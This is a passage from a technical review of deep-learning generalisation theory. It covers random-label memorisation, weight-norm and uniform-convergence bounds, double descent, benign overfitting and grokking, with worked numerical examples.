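When some of the labels were random, accuracy on held-out examples peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it went on to fit the wrong labels. Over the same period, more and more held-out examples lay so close to a boundary between classes that a tiny change to the image could change the network's answer. Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. They also found that dropout could hinder networks from fitting random labels while barely reducing accuracy on real photographs, though the ImageNet runs show that dropout doesn't always prevent such fitting.

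These differences in behaviour during training make it very unlikely that the networks only memorised the real data, but they don't measure how much of it the networks memorised. Arpit and colleagues defined memorisation as whatever networks do when trained on noise.

A network can learn more than the individual examples even when their labels are random. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, then continued training it on 25,000 different photographs. In one set-up, it learned the new set faster than a network starting from scratch, even when the new labels were also random. Larger weights can speed up later training, so the researchers scaled the weights back to their original overall size before the second round of training, and the advantage remained.

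This happened because the inputs were still real photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, for example, so small patches of an image vary much more in some directions than in others. Maennel and colleagues proved that, when inputs follow a bell curve, training on random labels aligns the variation of the first layer's weights with these directions. They drew new first-layer weights at random with the same pattern of variation, and a simple network that started from them learned almost as fast as the pretrained one. The new weights held no record of individual photographs, so the benefit must have come from general statistics of the images.

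Training on random labels can also impair later learning. With different starting weights and a different number of random classes, the pretrained network learned the new photographs more slowly. Many units in its later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding after the switch. In both set-ups, its final accuracy on new photographs with true labels was lower than without pretraining. A network trained on random labels learns no rule for the labels, because there is none, but its parameters contain more than a list of examples and their labels.

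### The size of the weights

If the number of weights doesn't decide whether a network generalises, perhaps their size does. A network with very small weights can't change its output sharply between similar inputs, which makes it hard to fit arbitrary labels. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, made this precise for units with a smooth, S-shaped response. Let *A* be the largest sum of weight magnitudes at any unit, *n* the number of input coordinates and *m* the number of training examples. For two layers, the true error is at most an estimate based on the training examples plus a term that grows like

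*A*³ × √(log *n* / *m*).

The number of units doesn't appear in this term, so a network can grow without weakening the guarantee, as long as *A* stays the same and the network still fits well. Doubling *A* makes the term eight times as large, and offsetting that takes 64 times as many examples. With 3,072 inputs and 50,000 examples, and leaving out constants, the term is about 0.1 at *A* = 2 and 12.7 at *A* = 10. The term grows much faster with *A* in deeper networks. In the general version that Bartlett (1996) had presented earlier, the exponent on *A* is 6 for three layers and 10 for four.

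Bartlett's theorem resolves the classical worry in principle, because it shows that even a network with a huge number of parameters can have a guarantee on its error on new examples. In practice the guarantee is often too loose to be useful, and the size of the weights is an unreliable guide to that error. Zhang and colleagues fitted the handwritten digits in MNIST exactly, using a simpler method that picks the smallest weights that fit. When they preprocessed the images, the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, but error on new digits fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

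Later bounds measure how far training moves the weights from their starting values, which is often a much smaller number. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) bring such a bound below 1 for heavily overparameterised two-layer networks. They trained networks of up to 262,144 units on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, and somewhat smaller ones on photographs of aeroplanes and cars. A bound below 1 is progress, though guessing between two classes already gives an error of 0.5. For networks of practical size, *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and weight size as vacuous.

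### A classifier that stores noise and still generalises

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that the method itself might be at fault, so better bounds of the same kind might not close the gap. They first trained a five-layer network on MNIST with increasing numbers of examples, *m*. Test error fell in proportion to *m*^(−0.43), but two leading bounds grew at least as fast as *m*^(0.68). At those rates, 16 times as much data cuts test error to about 30% of its previous level and makes the bounds at least 6.6 times as large. These results came from updating the weights after every example; with larger batches, the bounds scaled better with *m*.

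Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which point one way for one class and the opposite way for the other, and a huge number of noise coordinates unrelated to the class. Training adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, and uses the sum as the weights. The signals reinforce one another, but the sum also includes the noise of every training example.

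The signal pushes the output 4 units in the correct direction on any input. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 more, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. A new example's noise has no copy in the weights, and with 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, it typically shifts the output by only about 1 in either direction. The classifier is therefore almost always right on new examples.

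If we reverse the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the signal still contributes 4 but the noise contributes −32, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. This reversed set was exactly as probable as the original, because noise is equally likely to point either way. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of unlucky datasets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own reversed set. So even the best possible bound of this kind is close to 100%, although the true gap is close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that this holds even when the bound covers only the accurate classifiers that training produces.

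They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units that had learned to separate two spheres of slightly different radii. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong, although it did well on random new points.

The linear classifier stores both a rule and a record of its training examples in the same weights, and the record barely reduces its accuracy on new cases. Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) proved in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* that this combination also occurs in a two-layer network on a problem no linear classifier can solve. On that problem, any classifier that separates the training examples by nearly the widest possible margin generalises, even though it has to contain a component that memorises them.

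Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform bounds fail on constructed examples, for bounds that limit the gap between training and test error in both directions. They say uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with weight decay. Glasgow and colleagues later extended the failure to one-directional bounds, on the stronger assumption that a bound must work for a whole family of data sources. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates Nagarajan and Kolter's result by stating that they proved any uniform bound over a fixed class must be vacuous in deep learning.

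Other researchers found ways to keep using uniform convergence. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies it to a stand-in for the trained model, then separately bounds the difference between the two models. The stand-in could be the model that the same training would produce if the labels had no noise. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) proposes comparing the two errors only when a model fits its training set exactly. This excludes the reversed datasets, because the classifier gets them wrong.

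In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved that this restriction works for linear models that predict a number, when the inputs follow a bell curve. If the weights fit all *n* training examples exactly and have a length of at most *B*, the expected squared error on new cases is at most about *B*² times the average squared length of an input, divided by *n*. As in Bartlett's theorem, the bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. Its usefulness depends on how large the weights must be to fit every example, and a model barely big enough to fit them all may need very large weights.

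## Why can test error peak when a network is just large enough to fit its data?

Statistics textbooks describe a trade-off in choosing the size of a model. A model that is too small misses real patterns, and one that is too large also fits accidents of the training set, so test error should fall and then rise as the model grows. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model is just large enough to fit its training set exactly, and then falls again, a pattern they called double descent. Physicists had already seen such curves in 1989, as Wilson (2025) recounts in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*.

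The sharpest peak came from a random-features model, a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second is trained. Belkin and colleagues trained such models on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, one per training example, where the model couldn't classify new digits at all. With many more features, the error fell below that of every model with fewer than 10,000.

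When they trained both layers on 4,000 digits, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. Each of the network's ten outputs had to match a particular number for every digit, which makes 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 conditions, about one per parameter. This count is a poor guide when the network only has to pick the right class. It would put the threshold for ImageNet near a billion parameters, yet Zhang and colleagues' full-size Inception network fitted nearly all its ImageNet training photographs with far fewer.

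### Model size, training time and amount of data

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the peak in modern networks. They trained ResNet18s (18-layer convolutional networks) and five-layer convolutional networks on photographs, and transformers on translation. They varied the width of the layers and gave up to 20% of the photographs a wrong label.

With the original labels of CIFAR-10, the ResNets' test error only levelled off around the threshold. As the share of wrong labels grew, the plateau became a peak and moved towards larger networks, because wrong labels are harder to fit. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, test error peaked even with the original labels.

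A single network can cross the threshold as it trains longer. When a large ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, its test error fell, rose around the time it fit the training set, and then fell again. In a medium-sized network that barely fit the data by the end of training, the error fell and then rose, and in a very small network it kept falling.

Adding training data moves the threshold towards larger models, so it can make a model of a given size perform worse. Some of the transformers translated worse after training on 18,000 German–English sentence pairs than after training on 4,000, because they were well above the threshold for the smaller set but close to it for the larger one.

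To cover all three cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly:

effective model complexity = the largest *n* for which average training error on *n* examples is at most ε.

They used ε = 0.1. The definition resembles storage capacity, but it counts examples with their actual labels instead of bits of patternless data. Suppose a network can fit 60,000 correctly labelled photographs but only 30,000 when a fifth of the labels are wrong. With 50,000 training examples, it is past the threshold if the labels are correct and short of it if a fifth are wrong. The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't locate the peak because they don't depend on the labels or the length of training.

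Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that when effective complexity is well below or well above the number of examples, any change that raises it lowers test error. When the two are about equal, raising it may help or hurt. They had no principled way to choose ε or to define the width of the critical zone, and measuring effective complexity requires training the network on the kind of data in question. The conjecture therefore describes observed peaks better than it predicts new ones. Still, Morris and colleagues later found a similar peak in language models when a dataset's size in bits roughly matched the models' measured capacity.

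### The peak in linear regression

Linear regression has the same peak, and we can calculate it there. The model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the products to predict a number. The training answers come from the same calculation with the true weights, plus random noise.

Suppose there is one training example with one feature. The true weight is 1, the feature happens to be 0.1 and the noise is 0.5, so the training answer is 0.6. The only weight that fits is 6, because 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. If new inputs have a variance of 1, the squared error on them averages (6 − 1)² = 25.

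If we add an irrelevant second feature whose value in this example is 1, many pairs of weights fit, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.06 and 0.59. The expected squared error on new inputs drops to (0.06 − 1)² + 0.59², or about 1.24, because the extra parameter lets the model fit the same noisy answer with much smaller weights. But the model has learned almost nothing, since predicting zero every time would have an error of 1.

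Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent by itself finds the smallest weights that fit the data if the weights start at zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights never leave the space those inputs span, and the only exact fit in that space is the smallest one.

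Let *n* be the number of examples, *p* the number of parameters and γ = *p*/*n*. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and *r*² the sum of the squared true weights. In the simplest case the features are isotropic, so they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The excess error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true pattern on new inputs.

Below the threshold, where *p* is less than *n*, only the noise causes errors. For inputs that follow a bell curve, a standard result on random matrices puts the expected excess error at σ² × *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1). In effect, each of the *p* weights carries an error that the *n* − *p* spare examples average out, and near the threshold hardly any are spare. Dividing top and bottom by *n* gives, for large datasets,

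excess error = σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1.

Above the threshold, the training inputs span only *n* of the *p* dimensions, so the model misses whatever part of the true weights lies outside that span. No direction is special, so the span captures a share *n*/*p* of *r*² on average and the model misses *r*²(1 − 1/γ). The noise adds σ² × *n*/(*p* − *n* − 1). This time there are *n* noise values to fit, and the *p* − *n* spare parameters dilute them. Together,

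excess error = *r*²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

With σ² = *r*² = 1, the formulas give:

| Parameters per example (γ) | Error from missing the pattern | Error from noise | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.09 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of *r*², which is 1 here. Above the threshold, the total excess error is 1 + 1/(γ(γ − 1)), which is always greater than 1. It falls by 90% between γ = 1.1 and γ = 10, but the larger model is still slightly worse than one that always predicts zero. The error falls because the weights shrink towards zero, with their expected sum of squares dropping from about 10.9 to 0.21. A second descent can therefore happen without the model capturing the pattern any better, so on its own it isn't evidence that the model has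 learned a rule.

A stronger signal helps somewhat. With *r*² = 5, the model predicts better than one that always outputs zero once γ passes 1.25. Its error then falls to 3.5 at about γ = 1.8 before rising back towards 5. A model with half as many parameters as examples has an error of only 1.

These calculations keep *r*² fixed as features are added, so the problem itself changes as the model grows, with the same amount of signal spread over more features. Hastie and colleagues also studied a case closer to real data, in which a few hidden quantities determine the answer and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. Extra features then help the model estimate those quantities, much as extra thermometers help measure a room's temperature, so the second descent does come from a better grasp of the pattern. For natural settings of this model, the error keeps falling past the threshold and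 is lowest when parameters vastly outnumber examples.

They also added a penalty on large weights and tuned its strength. When the model could see only some of the features that mattered, the best penalised model had about as many parameters as examples, the same size at which the unpenalised model did worst. The examples therefore contain enough information for good predictions at that size, and the unpenalised model's test error is high because it is forced to fit all of them exactly.

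### When fitting noise does little harm

A model past the threshold still fits all the noise in its training answers. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this barely affects the model's predictions, which depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions.

Fitting noise is nearly harmless if the inputs vary strongly in a few directions that carry the pattern and weakly in a huge number of others. The model can then fit the noise with its weights for the weak directions, and the effects of those weights mostly cancel out on new examples, as they did in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier.

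To state this exactly, let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the inputs in each direction, from largest to smallest. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the directions after the first *k*:

*r*ₖ = (sum of λᵢ for *i* > *k*) / λₖ₊₁

*R*ₖ = (sum of λᵢ for *i* > *k*)² / (sum of λᵢ² for *i* > *k*).

If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both ranks are simply the number of directions. If a few dominate, both are smaller. Let *k*\* be the smallest *k* for which *r*ₖ is at least a constant times *n*, so that the directions after it are numerous and even enough to absorb noise. Provided *k*\* is small enough compared with *n*, the noise costs, up to constant factors,

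σ² × (*k*\*/*n* + *n*/*R*ₖ\*).

The first term is the usual error from estimating *k*\* weights from *n* examples, and the second is the error from noise in the weak directions.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.00001. Then *k*\* is 10 and the bracket is 10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.011, so fitting the noise exactly adds very little to the test error. If 2,000 directions with variance 0.005 each replace the million weak ones, the total variance is the same but the second term rises to 0.5, and fitting the noise adds substantially to the test error.

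The model must also learn the pattern, which requires *r*₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, to be small compared with the number of examples. In the example with a million weak directions, *r*₀ is 20 and there are 1,000 examples. Isotropic features don't meet this condition because their *r*₀ equals *p*. This is why the model in the last row of the table misses 90% of the signal, even though noise adds only 0.11 to the error.

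These conditions can be hard to meet. Fitting noise becomes harmless as data accumulates only if α is exactly 1, when there are infinitely many directions whose variances shrink like 1/*k*^α, up to a logarithmic factor. If the variances shrink faster, the weak directions can't absorb the noise. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but far exceeds the number of examples, because a little equal random variation in every direction can then be enough. The results also depend on measuring the size of the weights by their sum of squares. For other measures, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that the outcome can differ greatly depending on whether the inputs follow a bell curve.

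### A peak with no rule to learn

If the peak came from a conflict between storing examples and learning a rule, it should vanish when there is no rule to learn. Cheng and Spiegel (2026) tested such a case in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 photographs with entirely random labels. The test photographs also had random labels, so the best possible prediction is a probability of 10% for every class, which gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

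Test loss still peaked near the threshold. At width 14, eight separately trained networks had an average test loss of 8.659 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. An even guess would give it 1 in 10. Networks that could only just fit the random labels made extremely confident predictions about new photographs, with no basis for that confidence. The loss fell again in wider networks, even though the labels still had no pattern to learn.

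Cheng and Spiegel compared these networks with an approximate Bayesian ensemble. A Bayesian prediction averages over all parameter settings, weighted by how well each fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. They approximated this average by adding random noise to every training step, so that the parameters kept moving instead of settling, and averaging the predicted probabilities from eight such runs. At width 14 the ensemble's loss was 2.303 nats, the lowest possible. Doubling the length of the runs or halving the step size changed its loss by at most 0.019 nats in the cases they checked.

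The gap of 6.356 nats between the two suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on one fitted setting of the parameters when many others also fit the data. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged 16 ordinarily trained networks, the peak shrank but remained, so the added noise and the prior plausibilities probably matter too. Their mathematical analysis gives only an upper bound on the loss, and they haven't proved that their runs sample the parameter settings correctly.

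### Disputes about the peak

In 2023 Curth and colleagues argued that double descent comes from counting parameters in two different ways along one axis. The clearest example is the forests of decision trees in the original study by Belkin and colleagues. A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort inputs into groups called leaves, and gives one answer per leaf. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it fitted the data, then kept the trees at that size and averaged more and more of them. Adding leaves lets a tree store more, while averaging more trees smooths the predictions. When both are plotted on one axis, the second descent starts where the study switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

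In linear regression, the switch is less obvious. Below the threshold, each new feature gives the fit another direction to use. Above it, the fit always uses *n* directions, and new features only change which ones. Curth and colleagues proposed counting the parameters a model effectively uses. Plotted against that count, test error follows the familiar U-shaped curve. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends this approach to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and finds that larger networks don't necessarily compute more complex functions on unseen photographs.

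*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) supports part of this criticism. In their main experiment with two-layer networks on MNIST, Belkin and colleagues used random starting weights above the threshold, but below it they started each larger network from the trained weights of a smaller one. The second descent begins exactly at this switch and may well result from it. But Belkin and colleagues had also tried random starts at every size, and saw a noisier version of the same curve. The 2026 paper also reports double descent in networks trained on CIFAR data with the same kind of start at every size, and in random-features models and forests.

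Test error does peak, at least when plotted against the raw number of parameters, and for linear regression this has been proved. Curth and colleagues are right that this number is a bad measure of how complicated the fitted function is. A network with more capacity may compute a simpler function, which weakens the inference that a network with ample capacity to store its examples has merely stored them.

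Another objection is that the peak hardly matters in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that ordinary regularisation, including stopping training early, should remove it, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Nakkiran and colleagues mostly agree about early stopping, but they found a peak in ResNets on CIFAR-100 even when they stopped training at the best point. Belkin and colleagues also warn that the peak is narrow, so a study that samples only a few model sizes can miss it. Jeffares and van der Schaar are probably right that few practitioners will run into the peak, but it can still test what capacity explains even if it is rare.

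### What capacity leaves to inductive bias

Capacity predicts fairly well where test error peaks, provided we measure it with the actual labels and training procedure. It is much less useful for predicting test error beyond the peak, where every model fits the training set perfectly. There the error depends on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

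Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting curves through the same ten points with 40 random features and with 4,000. Both models have more than enough parameters, and both curves pass through every point. But the larger model can fit the points exactly in more ways, including some with smaller weights. By their measure, the size of the weights is 159 in the larger model and 695 in the smaller one, and the larger model's curve is visibly smoother. That smoothness helps when the true pattern is smooth.

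*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports something similar for neural networks. It measures how many directions in parameter space the training data determine. Among networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, this number correlated well with test performance, and it could fall as the networks grew. Wilson describes such behaviour as a soft preference, which makes simple solutions more likely without ruling out others.

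Whether the preference for small weights helps depends on the data. Hastie and colleagues used the same smallest-weights solution for isotropic features and for noisy readings of a few hidden quantities. With ten parameters per example, the model has the same capacity to store its training answers in both cases, but it can end up close to predicting zero with the isotropic features and close to the true pattern with the noisy readings. We can calculate which will happen for linear models, but Huang and Deng (2026) write in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that a complete theory of deep networks is still missing.

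## Why do some networks learn the rule long after storing the answers?

During a single training run, a network can fit its training set first by storing the answers and much later by computing them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this in *Grokking*, which gave the effect its name. They trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. Most tables used arithmetic modulo 97, and a few combined rearrangements of five objects. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network could learn about it only from the equations it appeared in. The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols.

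In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table, or 4,656 entries. It fitted them almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps (parameter updates). Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only after nearly a million steps. Loss on that half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall again. Anyone who stopped training before then would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

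A list of the 4,656 answers takes about 31,000 bits. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, the lowest of the capacity estimates above, the network's 400,000 parameters could hold ten times as much. A lack of room is therefore very unlikely to be the reason the network learned the rule.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On one table of rearrangements, when the training set held 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. But networks trained on 95% of the table for the short formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 never generalised within the time allowed.

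### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network computes once it generalises. It was a one-layer transformer, trained with weight decay on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, or about 3,830 sums. Its algorithm turns numbers into angles, like the hours on a clock face:

1. The first layer turns each number *a* into the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/113. The whole number *k* is called the frequency, and it sets how far the angle turns when *a* goes up by one.
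2. The middle layers combine the values for *a* and *b* into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. They use the school identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output layer computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
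4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Arithmetic modulo 5 is small enough to follow by hand. Take 4 + 3, which is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is 72°, so 4 becomes 288° and 3 becomes 216°. Their cosines are 0.309 and −0.809, and their sines are −0.951 and −0.588. The first identity gives 0.309 × (−0.809) − (−0.951) × (−0.588) = −0.809, and the second gives 0.588. Those are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is two units. The full sum of the angles is 504°, but 504° and 144° point the same way, so the circle takes care of the remainder without any further step. The scores for the five possible answers are:

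| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and partly cancel at every other answer. The network, working modulo 113, used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because with any single frequency, some wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 gets that score. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer totals about 1.4, against 5 for the right one.

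To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing nearly everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts outside the algorithm had been making the predictions slightly worse. The network applies the same procedure to all 12,769 sums, whether or not they were in the training set, so the procedure is a rule in the sense used here.

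### The rule forms before test accuracy rises

Once they knew the five frequencies, the researchers could measure how far the algorithm had developed at earlier points in training. They calculated the loss using only those frequencies (the restricted loss) and the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed (the excluded loss). Removing the frequencies should barely affect a network that still answers from stored examples.

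For the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network answered more and more of the training questions by rotation. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the weights also shrank sharply and what remained of the stored answers disappeared. Until then, these remnants had probably been producing wrong answers to new sums that outweighed the right ones.

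The network was answering from storage at epoch 1,400 and using a rule at epoch 14,000. Its architecture and number of parameters, roughly 226,000 judging by the layer sizes, were the same at both epochs. Any storage capacity calculated from the network's size and training procedure is therefore also the same, so it can't show which method the network was using.

The two measures depend on knowing the finished algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when test accuracy would rise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

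### The weight cost of a list

Why would training replace a list that already works? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give an answer in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, where a circuit is any mechanism inside a network that produces answers. With weight decay of strength λ, training minimises

training loss + (λ/2) × (sum of squared parameters).

The first term falls when the network gives right answers higher scores, which usually takes larger weights, and the second term penalises larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. Even when the network already answers every training question correctly, training can lower the sum of the two terms by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one. If the rule is more efficient than the stored answers but takes longer to develop, the network relies on the stored answers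 first and later replaces them with the rule.

Varma and colleagues showed in a small simulation that these ingredients are enough to produce the delay. When the rule needed half as much weight as the list and developed more slowly, test loss fell after a delay. When the rule needed twice as much weight, test loss never fell. When both developed at the same speed, test loss fell without a delay.

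The list should need larger weights as the training set grows, because each new example is one more thing to store. A rule already covers the new example, so the weights it needs should stay the same size. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the rule needs smaller weights than the list. To test this, the researchers trained some networks on random labels and others on so much of the addition table modulo 113 that nearly all of their output came from the rotation algorithm. For a given score, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, and the others did not. Results varied a lot between runs, though, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than the rule did.

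The theory also predicts that a network will lose the rule if its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they got every sum right, then continued training them on a small part of the same table, still correctly labeled. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The researchers call this ungrokking. As they had predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion.

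Near the critical training-set size, neither circuit should have a clear advantage. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, which they reached long after fitting the training set. Another network, trained on 1,532 sums, stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%.

Storing 2,000 answers takes about 13,700 bits, and a transformer of this size could probably store more than ten times that, so the critical size is not the point where storage runs out. It is also less definite than in the theory. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with some 2,000 examples, but networks that started with the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept because the starting point affects which circuits form during training.

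### Delays without weight decay

Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their best-known run, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues accept this and suspect that gradient descent has a similar effect by itself, which weight decay adds to.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a two-layer network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network generalised late even though its weights grew overall, the opposite of what we would expect if late generalisation depended on shrinking weights.

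Their explanation starts from the fact that a network can sometimes fit its training set while its weights barely move. As long as the weights *w* stay close to their starting values *w*₀, the output for an input *x* is approximately

*f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀),

where ∇*f* lists how much the output changes with each weight. This is linear regression on features fixed by the random start. Researchers call training in this regime lazy. If the starting features don't suit the task, the network fits the training set but fails on new cases. It generalises only later, when the weights have moved far enough for the features themselves to change, which is called rich training or feature learning.

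The delay also requires an intermediate amount of data. For a target that is a quadratic function of *D* inputs, a network with fixed features needs on the order of *D*² examples, while one that adapts its features can manage with roughly *D*. For 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constant factors. Between these amounts, a network that begins lazily, with nearly fixed features, can fit the data long before it generalises. With too few examples it never generalises, and with enough, training and test loss fall together.

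Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by changing a single factor that multiplies the network's output. With a large factor, a tiny change in the weights can fit the training set, so the features hardly change and training stays lazy for longer. Raising the factor lengthened the delay, and lowering it eliminated it. The same method worked on the transformer from Nanda and colleagues' experiment, and on handwritten digits, where they didn't change the size of the starting weights.

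Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved a related result in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They start a network with weights α times the usual size and apply a small weight decay λ. At first the decay shrinks all the weights in proportion, to about αe^(−λ*t*) times the usual size after training time *t*, and the network behaves lazily. The weights are back to the usual size when

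*t* = (ln α)/λ,

and around then the network moves sharply towards solutions with the smallest weights. With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, this happens at about *t* = 4,600, and halving the decay doubles the wait. The theorem needs some weight decay. Without any, their networks still learned modular addition perfectly in the end, but the change was no longer sudden.

In one example, Lyu and colleagues trained a model on 5% of the entries in an ordinary multiplication table for the numbers 0 to 96. The model fitted those entries within about ten steps, but its error on the missing ones fell only after about a million. According to their theory, the early solution is practically a lookup table, which reproduces the given entries and their mirror images and puts 0 everywhere else. The later solution isn't always better, though. Lyu and colleagues also constructed data that suited the kind of solution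 favored early in training, and a network trained on it fell from 100% test accuracy to nearly 50% as training continued.

The experiments with the output factor are strong evidence that a lazy start can cause the delay. Varma and colleagues' theory assumes that the rule develops slowly but doesn't explain why, which laziness can. Laziness doesn't explain ungrokking, however, because those networks had already learned their features before they lost the rule. The size of the weights needed to store the answers does explain it. Laziness therefore seems to explain why the rule arrives late, and weight size why the network ends up using the rule instead of the stored answers when weight decay is present.

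*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines these explanations. In its analysis, the network first fits the training examples exactly in a fast "lazy" phase. Its weights then drift slowly towards smaller values while it continues to fit the examples exactly. Weight decay triggers or speeds up this second phase. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between the size of the weights and delayed generalisation as unclear.

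### Network complexity during training

If a network replaces its stored answers with a rule, it should become simpler even though it has as many parameters as before. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* by compressing networks at many points in training. They trained the networks on 20% or 30% of the entries in the tables for all four arithmetic operations modulo 113.

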